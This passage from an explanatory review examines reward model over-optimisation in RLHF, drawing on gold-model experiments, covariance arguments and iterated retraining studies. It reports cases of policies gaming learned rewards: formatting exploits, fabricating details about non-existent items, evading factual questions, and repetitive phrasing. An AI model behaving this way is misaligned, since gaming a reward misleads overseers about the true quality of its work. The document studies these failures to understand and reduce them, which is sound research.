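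Ackermann and colleagues report no run in which they refitted the reward model without weights. That comparison matters because refitting can help even without correcting for covariate shift. If a second round of training gives the reward model different accidental errors, a policy that scored well because of the first errors loses that advantage. The improvement would then come from undoing selection error.

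Two further results fit the theory poorly. The theory requires refitting after every policy update, but refitting more often gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value function, the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward, needs time to adjust to each new reward model. Flattening the weights less didn't clearly help either. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no trend.

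A toy experiment matches the theory better. The policy chose points on a plane, the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, and the researchers used the full weights. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then declined. Refitting brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages. This shows that the mechanism can operate as Ackermann and colleagues describe, but their language-model results are much weaker evidence that it was operating in those experiments.

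### How a small average error permits a large loss

According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with a large regret. Regret is how far a policy's true reward falls short of what a better policy would have earned.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on a closely related effect. They measure how far a desirable policy lies from the starting one by a coverage coefficient C, the average of π_desirable/π_start over the desirable policy's outputs. If the desirable policy keeps only the best 1% of the starting policy's answers, C is 100. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. For any method of choosing answers, Huang and colleagues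 proved that there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C at 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the regret can reach 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the average error can be small even when a few answers are scored very badly. A scorer that is wrong by a full point on 1% of answers, and exactly right on the rest, has a mean squared error of only 0.01. If the best answers lie in that 1%, the scorer can't reliably help find them. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much regret to expect from an ordinary reward model.

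If every score is within ε of the true value, the highest-scoring output is at most 2ε worse than the best one, so large losses require large errors somewhere. If the average error is small before optimisation, outputs with large errors must be rare at that point, which is a good reason to expect over-optimisation to involve unusual outputs. But the average error may not be small. A reward model that picks the preferred summary only about 72% of the time may well have large errors on ordinary outputs too.

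### Every change in average error is a covariance

The formal claim at the start of this section has a short proof. Let e(y) be the error on output y, meaning its proxy score minus its true value. Let w(y) = π_new(y)/π_old(y) be the density ratio, which tells how many times likelier the output has become. To average something over the new policy's outputs, one can average it over the old policy's outputs and weight each by w, provided that the old policy could produce everything the new one does. The new average error is therefore E_old[w·e]. The weights themselves average 1 under the old policy, because probabilities add up to 1. So

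E_new[e] − E_old[e] = E_old[w·e] − E_old[w] × E_old[e] = Cov_old(w, e).

The average error rises exactly when the outputs that became likelier are, on balance, the ones the scorer overrates. The same holds if the prompts change, with w as the ratio for each prompt-output pair, so the identity covers external covariate shift as well as the shift the optimiser induces. The identity fails if the true objective changes, as in concept shift.

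*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which the policy that moves further ends up with less error. Three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second one a point, so the average error is 0.33.

| New probabilities | KL divergence | Covariance of w and e | New average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 nats | −0.18 | 0.15 |
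| 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 nats | +0.07 | 0.40 |

The policy in the first row moved about twenty times as far in KL terms, but away from the overrated output.

A covariance is a product of three factors, which separates the two explanations more clearly:

change in average error = SD(w) × SD(e) × correlation of w and e.

SD(w), the standard deviation of the density ratio, measures how far the policy has moved. SD(e) measures how much the scorer's errors vary under the old policy. The correlation measures how closely the movement follows the errors. For best-of-100, SD(w) is about 7.0 whatever feature the selection uses. In the earlier example with independent normal noise, the correlation was 0.25 when selecting on the proxy score and 0 when selecting on a feature unrelated to the error.

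Distance can therefore limit the damage without causing it. The variance of w is a standard quantity, the chi-squared divergence (χ²), and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to guarantee improvement. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the starting policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

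If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. Best-of-100 has a χ² of about 49, which raises the threshold to 4.2 standard deviations, but with normally distributed scores the proxy gains only 2.5. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even though the true value kept rising in the earlier example. Wahi derives a similar limit from KL divergence. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M × √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats that is a tenth of the range. By 2 nats it is the whole range, so the limit no longer excludes any possible change, and language models often move further than that in training.

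The identity leaves open why w came to correlate with e. Selecting for the proxy score is one answer. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, maximising a reward with a KL penalty amounts to an exponential tilting of the starting policy. The ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by exp(proxy score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a given prompt, w then depends on the proxy score and nothing else. When the penalty is strong, so that the policy moves only slightly,

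Cov(w, e) ≈ (1/β) × [Var(e) + Cov(true value, e)].

If a scorer's errors vary, optimisation raises the average error from the first step, among outputs that the starting policy already produces. The exception is a scorer that underrates good outputs and overrates bad ones strongly enough to cancel the variance of its errors. A calibrated scorer meets this condition, because outputs with a given score have that true value on average. This is why shrinking noisy scores towards their average can correct the forecast for a selected output.

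The error can also come from unfamiliar answers, as in the straight-line reward model. When the mean of x moved from 0 to 1, the average error rose from 0 to 1. It would also have risen to 1 if something had pushed the mean to −1, against the proxy score. Any change in the mean makes this reward model overrate the answers, whether the change raises the score or lowers it. But when the error is independent noise, a shift that doesn't select for the score leaves the average error unchanged. The covariance identity holds in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

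Some accounts mention both mechanisms without separating them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, says that reward hacking can be viewed as decision-making under a misspecified model, and traces it to outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. It then compares the shift to selective inference, which points to a different cause, namely drawing conclusions from data that also guided the choice of what to test.

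### Over-optimisation without any training data

Over-optimisation can happen without a shift away from the proxy's training data, because it can happen with a proxy that was never trained. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small decision problems such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random networks of up to 512 states and branching trees. In each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They gave the optimiser each proxy as a complete list of rewards, so there was no learned reward model and no training data.

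They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell below a level it had reached earlier. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, and nobody picks proxies at random, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. But the result shows that a wrong reward is enough to cause such a fall.

Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the policy in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides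 along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

For example, a robot might start by dividing its time equally among idling, cleaning and rearranging furniture. Its designers value only cleaning, at 1 point, but the proxy gives 2 points for cleaning and 3 for rearranging.

| Stage | Idling | Cleaning | Rearranging | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
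| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| No idle time left | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

At first, the steepest increase in proxy reward comes from moving time out of idling and giving some of it to cleaning. Once the idle time runs out, the proxy can rise only if rearranging replaces cleaning. The robot's policy has shifted, as the covariance identity requires, but the robot never does anything new, because each activity took up a third of its time from the beginning.

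Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop optimising. The proxy's gain per unit of movement shrinks along the route, and someone who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can calculate when further movement might start to do harm. Stopping there prevented every decline in their experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against every true reward within that angle. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing which situations are unfamiliar.

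Even a hand-written proxy arguably has a distribution it was meant for. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine typical behaviour and choose a reward that tracks their goal under that behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy that controlled some of the cars learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, was −2,280 under a model of human driving and −57,380 under this policy. With a penalty on χ² divergence from the human model, the true reward was −1,150.

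This reply works well for the traffic simulation, where the harmful behaviour was unusual, but less well for randomly generated rewards, which no designer chose with any behaviour in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their problem, a wrong reward, from the lack of coverage in training data that limits learning from a fixed dataset. Karwowski and colleagues accept that optimising a learned reward model is in effect a distributional shift. Their experiments show that over-optimisation can happen without missing data, but not how much missing data contributes when the scorer is a learned reward model.

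### Defects in rare and common outputs

Wahi compares two flawed scorers in a calculation with five possible outputs. Scorer A overrates two outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, while Scorer B makes its largest mistake on the most common output.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
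| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Best-of-n then gives the following results, calculated from these values:

| Scorer | Draws | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| A | 8 | 1.1 nats | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| A | 64 | 2.9 nats | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| A | 4,096 | 5.3 nats | 1.00 | 0.10 |
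| B | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 nats | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| B | 8 | 0.7 nats | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With scorer A, the true value follows the familiar curve. It more than doubles as selection moves from output a to output c, then collapses once there are enough draws to find output e. With scorer B, the true value falls immediately, and four draws remove most of it at a KL divergence of half a nat. A policy that always produces output a is no more than 0.7 nats from the starting policy, because a already made up half the outputs.

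Wahi obtained the same contrast with two other optimisers. One could shift probability freely among the outputs, subject to an increasingly weak KL penalty. Under scorer A its true value peaked at 0.67 and fell to 0.40 by the end of the run, while under scorer B it declined from the start. The other could move probability only along one fixed direction and within a limit, as a rough stand-in for editing a prompt. This restriction protected it under scorer A, where it ended with a true value of 0.60. The restriction helped little under scorer B, whose mistake was close to the starting distribution, and the optimiser ended with a true value of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87.

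Wahi concludes that distance from the starting policy may help to control error but isn't always the cause of it. The calculation supports this because one counterexample is enough. It doesn't show which kind of defect is more common, because Wahi chose the values and didn't test a language model.

There is some reason to expect type A defects in learned reward models. An output that made up half the training data would appear in many comparisons, so training would normally correct a score that was wrong by 0.9. Errors on rare outputs can survive because few comparisons would expose them. Type B defects can also survive if the annotators themselves prefer the bad output, as with the robotic hand that blocked its viewers' line of sight, or if the reward model can't represent what is wrong with that output.

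### Which part of the dispute is about words?

Some critics object that distribution shift is too common to explain anything, because real systems constantly receive inputs that differ from their training data. If every failure that didn't occur in training counts as distribution shift, then serious failures in use are distribution shift by definition, and the term no longer narrows down the cause. Similarly, humans are dangerous to other species because they can think and plan, and the fact that many humans live in places where they didn't evolve doesn't explain the danger.

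Defenders answer that the concept still usefully sorts failures into two groups that call for different remedies. When a system misbehaves in use, either it behaved that way in training and nobody recognised the behaviour as bad, or training didn't include similar enough situations. Wahi's scorers fit this division. Anyone who could judge output a correctly would find scorer B's mistake in a handful of samples, whereas finding scorer A's worst mistake takes about 200 samples on average.

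The reply succeeds only if we can decide which situations are "sufficiently similar". That is easy with five outputs. But a language model's long answers almost never repeat, so nearly every answer is literally new, and whether training covered it depends on which similarity measure we choose. If we don't choose that measure independently, the critics are right, because we can call any overrated answer unfamiliar after the fact.

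Ackermann and colleagues count a change in the policy's own outputs as distribution shift, while Wibowo and colleagues don't. This is a difference in wording. The covariance identity holds under either usage, and no experiment could favour one.

An experiment can settle whether unfamiliar outputs or selection for high scores made w correlate with e. It would compare the optimised policy with control policies that moved equally far for other reasons. Real reward models may fall between the straight-line example and independent noise, and the answer may depend on the direction of the movement, so one control policy is unlikely to be enough.

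A simpler test of Ackermann and colleagues' method would be to refit the reward model on the same comparisons with equal weights and change nothing else. If the win rate stayed near 71.7% over several runs, the weighting would not be responsible for the improvement. If it fell to about 67.5%, the level they reached by changing only the KL penalty, the weighting would explain the rest of the improvement. The win rate would probably stay near 71.7%, because the flattened weights differ so little from equal ones.

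## What do experiments with a known true reward show?

Measuring a scorer's errors requires knowing the true reward, but human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage of a training run. Many researchers, including Ackermann and colleagues, therefore use a gold reward model (gold model for short) instead. The gold model labels the comparisons that train a smaller proxy, then scores the policy optimised against that proxy. These experiments show that simple random noise can't be the only cause of over-optimisation. They are less good at separating the effects of selection from those of unfamiliar outputs, because both increase together in the basic design.

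### The gold-model design

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labelled as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Later experiments still copy this design, though the models are tiny by 2026 standards.

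According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the fact that a reward model can't fully represent human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues' argument depends on this limitation.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

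best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α governs the initial rise, and β governs how strongly the curve bends downwards. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. (The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails near the start.)

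In best-of-n sampling, the square root arises because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, while the KL divergence is roughly log n. Scores therefore rise in proportion to √KL.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

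These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a garbled sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

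### Why simple noise can't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients, α and β, using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Independent normal noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make the gold score fall. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional effect. They attribute β mostly to extremal effects, meaning the proxy's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

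Their proof assumes that true values are normally distributed and that errors are either normal or very small. The assumption about true values is unnecessary if errors are normal with the same spread for every output, because a higher score then implies a higher expected true value whatever the distribution of true values. This matters because real gold scores are not quite normal. Aouad and colleagues found that the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts were skewed in every case, with a longer tail on the low side.

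Kwa and colleagues showed that independent errors with heavy tails can return the average true value to its starting level, so such errors could explain a fall from the peak. Under best-of-n, no independent errors could explain a fall below the starting level. If errors are independent of true value, a better output is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, so selection can't lower the average from where it began. The fitted formula does fall below the starting level once d exceeds α/β. If a proxy's measured curve also falls below that level, the proxy's errors must depend on the output being scored.

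The fall in the true score doesn't show that the outputs were unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues reached the extremal explanation largely by elimination, and the true score also fell in Gui and colleagues' simulations and Wahi's calculation, neither of which required unfamiliar outputs. The coefficient β is therefore best read as a measure of everything that simple noise doesn't explain.

### Selection and distance rise together

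Drawing more samples selects more strongly for the proxy's errors and also picks rarer outputs, which the proxy's training data probably covered less well. More steps of reinforcement learning have both effects too, so Gao and colleagues' curves alone can't show how much of the fall in true reward comes from each.

In some later experiments, an external shift adds a third possible cause. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall when the reward came from written marking criteria instead of a learned reward model. In the medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. But the researchers measured the gold score on a benchmark that differed from the training data, so the policy also faced new kinds of question.

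Two of Gao and colleagues' results partly separate distance from selection. In one experiment, they added KL penalties of different strengths to reinforcement learning. At the same KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no higher gold scores. Distance alone therefore didn't determine how much the proxy overestimated a policy's quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

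At equal proxy scores, best-of-n and reinforcement learning also had fairly similar gold scores, even though reinforcement learning had a much larger KL distance. These results count against KL distance as a sufficient explanation, but they don't rule out unfamiliar outputs as a cause, since KL doesn't measure how unfamiliar outputs are to the proxy.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If unfamiliar outputs cause the fall, training a new reward model on the policy's latest outputs should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. Suppose that developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain from one round of length d/k:

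gold gain = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining for k rounds therefore adds β × d × log k to the gold score, or about 1.39 × β × d for four rounds. The α term doesn't change, because each new reward model is also noisy and the same share of the optimisation still selects for noise. On this account, retraining remedies the extremal effect but doesn't change the regressional effect.

This prediction concerns the gold score, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores is a poor substitute. If independent noise were the only problem, a new reward model with fresh errors would close the gap at once without improving the outputs. A narrower gap after retraining therefore fits both explanations.

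Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 prompts. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

The best version trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, and gold scores improved with each round. Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Improvements were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

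By then, however, the reward model had four times as many comparisons, and more data helps by itself. Gao and colleagues found that four times as many comparisons clearly improved the gold score, while training four times on the same comparisons didn't. Wolf and colleagues ran a fairer test that used only the latest round's comparisons, so the amount of data stayed constant. This version also prevented the collapse beyond 200 nats, although its gold scores between 50 and 200 nats were lower than the best version's.

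New comparisons therefore help even when the total number stays the same. This could be because they cover the policy's outputs better, or because the new reward model has different accidental errors. Training the new reward model on 1,000 fresh comparisons from the starting policy could separate these explanations, since it would change the accidental errors without improving coverage. Wolf and colleagues do not report such a run.

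They do report one result that favours coverage. As each policy trained, they measured how much the distribution of proxy scores differed from the distribution of gold scores. The difference shrank while the policy approached the outputs the reward model had trained on, and grew again once the policy moved past them. Selection error should instead build up from the first step. However, the measure compares overall distributions, so it can miss disagreements about individual answers.

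Gao and colleagues' prediction about α remains untested, because Wolf and colleagues didn't fit the formula to each round. In the version closest to the prediction's assumptions, each round continued from the previous policy. The policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. But they trained for 6,000 steps in every round instead of dividing a fixed distance between rounds, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

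In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried retraining a reward model on known exploits. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They used MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, in place of a gold model. During one training run, another language model identified 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once.

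The researchers then added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply lacked these behaviours and the other reply had them. When a new policy was trained against the new reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then declined while its reward kept climbing. The policy mostly used exploits that weren't on the original list.

Retraining the reward model on one optimised policy's outputs therefore didn't stop the next policy from over-optimising it. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors were on familiar outputs or new ones. Every preferred reply in the new pairs had scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and the pairs included no new human judgements, so retraining may have reinforced that model's other mistakes.

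### Keeping the policy within the training data

Another approach stops the policy from producing unfamiliar outputs instead of changing the reward model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained their proxies both to score answers and to predict the next token in the answers from their own training data. They classified an answer as unsupported if it contained any token to which the predictor assigned zero probability at that point.

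The researchers sorted all the answers that a policy produced during reinforcement learning into supported and unsupported, and paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported answers, not far above chance. Unsupported tokens also became much more common as ordinary training began to over-optimise the proxy.

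Dai and colleagues then changed the training so that unsupported tokens received the lowest possible value. With proxies of three sizes, the gold score kept rising with the proxy score, even at KL distances where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to over-optimise.

This result is some of the best evidence that outputs unfamiliar to the proxy contribute to the decline in true reward. The policy moved far from its starting point while training hard against an imperfect proxy, and the decline disappeared once the policy was restricted to outputs covered by the proxy's training data. The result also explains why a KL penalty is a crude remedy. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, but the outputs there are not the same as those covered by the proxy's training data.

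The accuracy figures still don't separate over-optimisation from distribution shift. Unsupported answers became more frequent as training went on, so they probably came from policies already optimised more strongly for the proxy's errors. Comparing supported and unsupported answers with the same proxy score would remove much of that difference. The training result has a similar weakness, because banning some tokens also removes some ways of exploiting the proxy. Banning the same number of tokens at random would show how much of the benefit comes from weaker optimisation.

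### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's outputs, whereas reinforcement learning can produce outputs that the starting policy almost never would. If an error appears only under reinforcement learning, it may depend on such outputs.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran both methods against the same proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The policies and proxies were small Qwen and Llama models. Because the Qwen proxy learned more from the same data, the researchers trained it on fewer comparisons so that both proxies picked the better answer 79.8% of the time. Any difference between the proxies then had to come from the kinds of error they made. The true reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter gold models.

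Wang and colleagues measure the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't back:

unbacked share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

The share is 0% if all of the gain is real and 100% if none of it is. It is negative if the gold score rose by more than the proxy score.

| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
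| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

By the end of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues think their KL penalty prevented a larger fall.

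Simple noise can account for most of the best-of-n column. The two proxies' scores correlated with the gold scores at about 0.71. If the scores are normal and measured in standard deviations, each unit of proxy gain should bring 0.71 units of gold gain, so 29% of the proxy gain should have no matching gold gain, however strong the selection. The average across the four best-of-n results is 31%. The comparison is rough, because the correlation may partly reflect differences between prompts, while best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt. Even so, explaining these results does not require unfamiliar outputs.

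Noise of this kind cannot fully explain the final results of reinforcement learning, because it would have kept the unbacked share near 29%. To find out which behaviours were responsible, Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the answers and scored them again. When both policy and proxy were Qwen models, formatting such as bullet points accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain at the end of reinforcement learning, but none under best-of-n.

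Best-of-n and reinforcement learning weren't compared at equal KL, so these results don't show that selection alone can't find the exploit. Best-of-n stopped at 256 samples, or about 4.5 nats, while reinforcement learning ended at 112 to 119 nats for the Qwen policies and 179 to 261 for the Llama policies. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, formatting wasn't yet contributing to the unbacked gain, although the policy had probably moved further than best-of-256 can. The exploit may therefore depend much more on how long the optimisation lasts than on which method is used.

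Formatting is also a doubtful example of an unfamiliar output. The rule that stripped it out changed two thirds of the answers Wang and colleagues examined, so the policy may have learned to produce more of something that appeared many times in the proxy's training data.

Wang and colleagues compared the unbacked shares at an equal KL of 4 nats to test whether policies exploit proxies from their own family more easily. They found no sign of this, but reinforcement learning had the lower unbacked share in three of the four pairings. One possible reason is that best-of-n picks each answer separately, so on every prompt it favours answers that the proxy overrates by chance. Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so accidental errors tend to cancel out and only systematic ones can be learned. If this is right, comparing the two methods separates accidental errors from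 systematic ones, which isn't the same as separating familiar outputs from unfamiliar ones.

The evidence for this idea is mixed. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning initially had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, and only later reached a higher peak gold score. Equal KL divergence from the initial policy doesn't mean equal selection, so it would be more informative to match the two methods on both KL and proxy gain, then check whether the same exploits appear.

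### Were the errors there before training?

An experiment can also check whether the scorer already makes errors on the starting policy's outputs. If it does, optimisation only has to make those outputs more likely. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws, novels and companies. An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify the item.

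Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy already scored made-up details above honest uncertainty, by 0.46 standard deviations on one starting policy's answers and 0.73 on the other's. The starting policies made up details in 83% and 95% of cases. After training against this proxy, they did so in 97% and 100%. The proxy's error concerned something that the policies did most of the time from the beginning. (The questions themselves were unusual, since the training prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist, so an external shift may have contributed to the error.)

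The Llama proxy was less predictable. It also preferred made-up details in the starting Llama policy's answers, by 0.56 standard deviations. But after training against the proxy, the policy made up details in only 30% of cases. Instead, it learned to avoid answering, often by explaining how to look the answer up. It left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 21% before training. Checking a proxy on the starting policy's outputs can therefore find some exploits in advance but miss others, such as this one.

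### Preference data and the KL budget

More preference data should reduce over-optimisation under either explanation, because it averages out accidental errors and also covers more outputs. Aouad and colleagues worked out how the amount of data limits the useful amount of optimisation. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

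√min(log M, K).

The formula combines two limits, and the smaller one applies. If true rewards are normally distributed, no policy within K nats of the starting policy can beat that policy's average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and choosing the one with the highest true reward would gain only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons contain no more information for the optimiser to use, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

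The limit is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, then recorded the highest average gold score reached by optimising against each proxy, using either best-of-n or a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning. A straight line in √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. The fit was almost as good when a third of the training labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the peaks' growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

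This experiment involved no policy training, and the training comparisons and test answers all came from the same unmodified language model. A shortage of preference data therefore limits the achievable reward even when the optimiser only selects among the kind of outputs the proxy was trained on. Wang and colleagues found something similar with best-of-64, where the unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

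These results can't show whether more data helps by improving coverage or by reducing accidental errors. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so coverage improved and accidental errors shrank together. An experiment could separate the two by fixing the total number of comparisons and varying how many prompts they cover. If concentrating the comparisons on a few prompts worked as well as spreading them over many, coverage of prompts would matter less than the total amount of data.

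The formula also implies that a KL of 10 nats is modest optimisation against a reward model trained on a million comparisons but excessive against one trained on a thousand. So two studies that find over-optimisation at different KL distances may differ only in how much data their proxies were trained on.

### What a gold model can't show

A gold model is a learned scorer, so it has errors too. If the proxy shares one of them, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the exploit will look like a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to be correlated, so their results may not carry over to human judgement. Their design also leaves out any mismatch between what annotators choose and what people want.

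When a policy has moved 100 nats or more from its starting point, its outputs may be as far from the gold model's training data as from the proxy's. A fall in the gold score could then be partly the gold model's error, and a plateau could hide a real decline. By construction, the experiment correctly measures the proxy's disagreement with the gold model, but the gold model tracks human preferences least reliably where over-optimisation is most severe.

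Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward more carefully than most. Their two gold models agreed on 91% of test pairs, and language-model judges from other families agreed with the combined gold reward on 85% to 87%. But the gold reward still missed some differences between policies. In one variant, they checked some training answers against the gold models and penalised those that the proxy had overrated. The resulting policy had the same average gold score as the ordinary one, but the judges preferred its answers over those of the starting policy 73.1% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the ordinary policy.

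Gold models are also more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, whereas human annotators disagree with one another and with themselves. The experiment therefore probably understates how much of the error comes from noisy labels.

Some failures can't show up when each answer is scored separately. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In the counselling task, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and a gold model could reasonably give it full marks, because the fault is the repetition across the whole set of outputs.

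This problem did show up on the external benchmark, MindEval. The counsellor's overall score fell from 3.69 at its peak to 3.39 near the end of training, and its score for natural, unrepetitive language fell most, from 3.29 to 2.52. Language models do the grading, so the benchmark is not the true objective either, but the overall score fell under all three judges that Baldo and colleagues tried.

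## Can a second scorer tell the two apart?

A second scorer can reveal errors that only the first makes, but it can't show on its own whether selection or unfamiliar outputs caused them. It also misses any error that both scorers make.

Developers who have no gold model can train a second scorer for the same property, called a control scorer, and track its score during optimisation without optimising for it. The gains look real if both scores rise together, but if only the optimised score rises, the optimiser seems to have exploited errors specific to that scorer.

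### Three classifiers for one property

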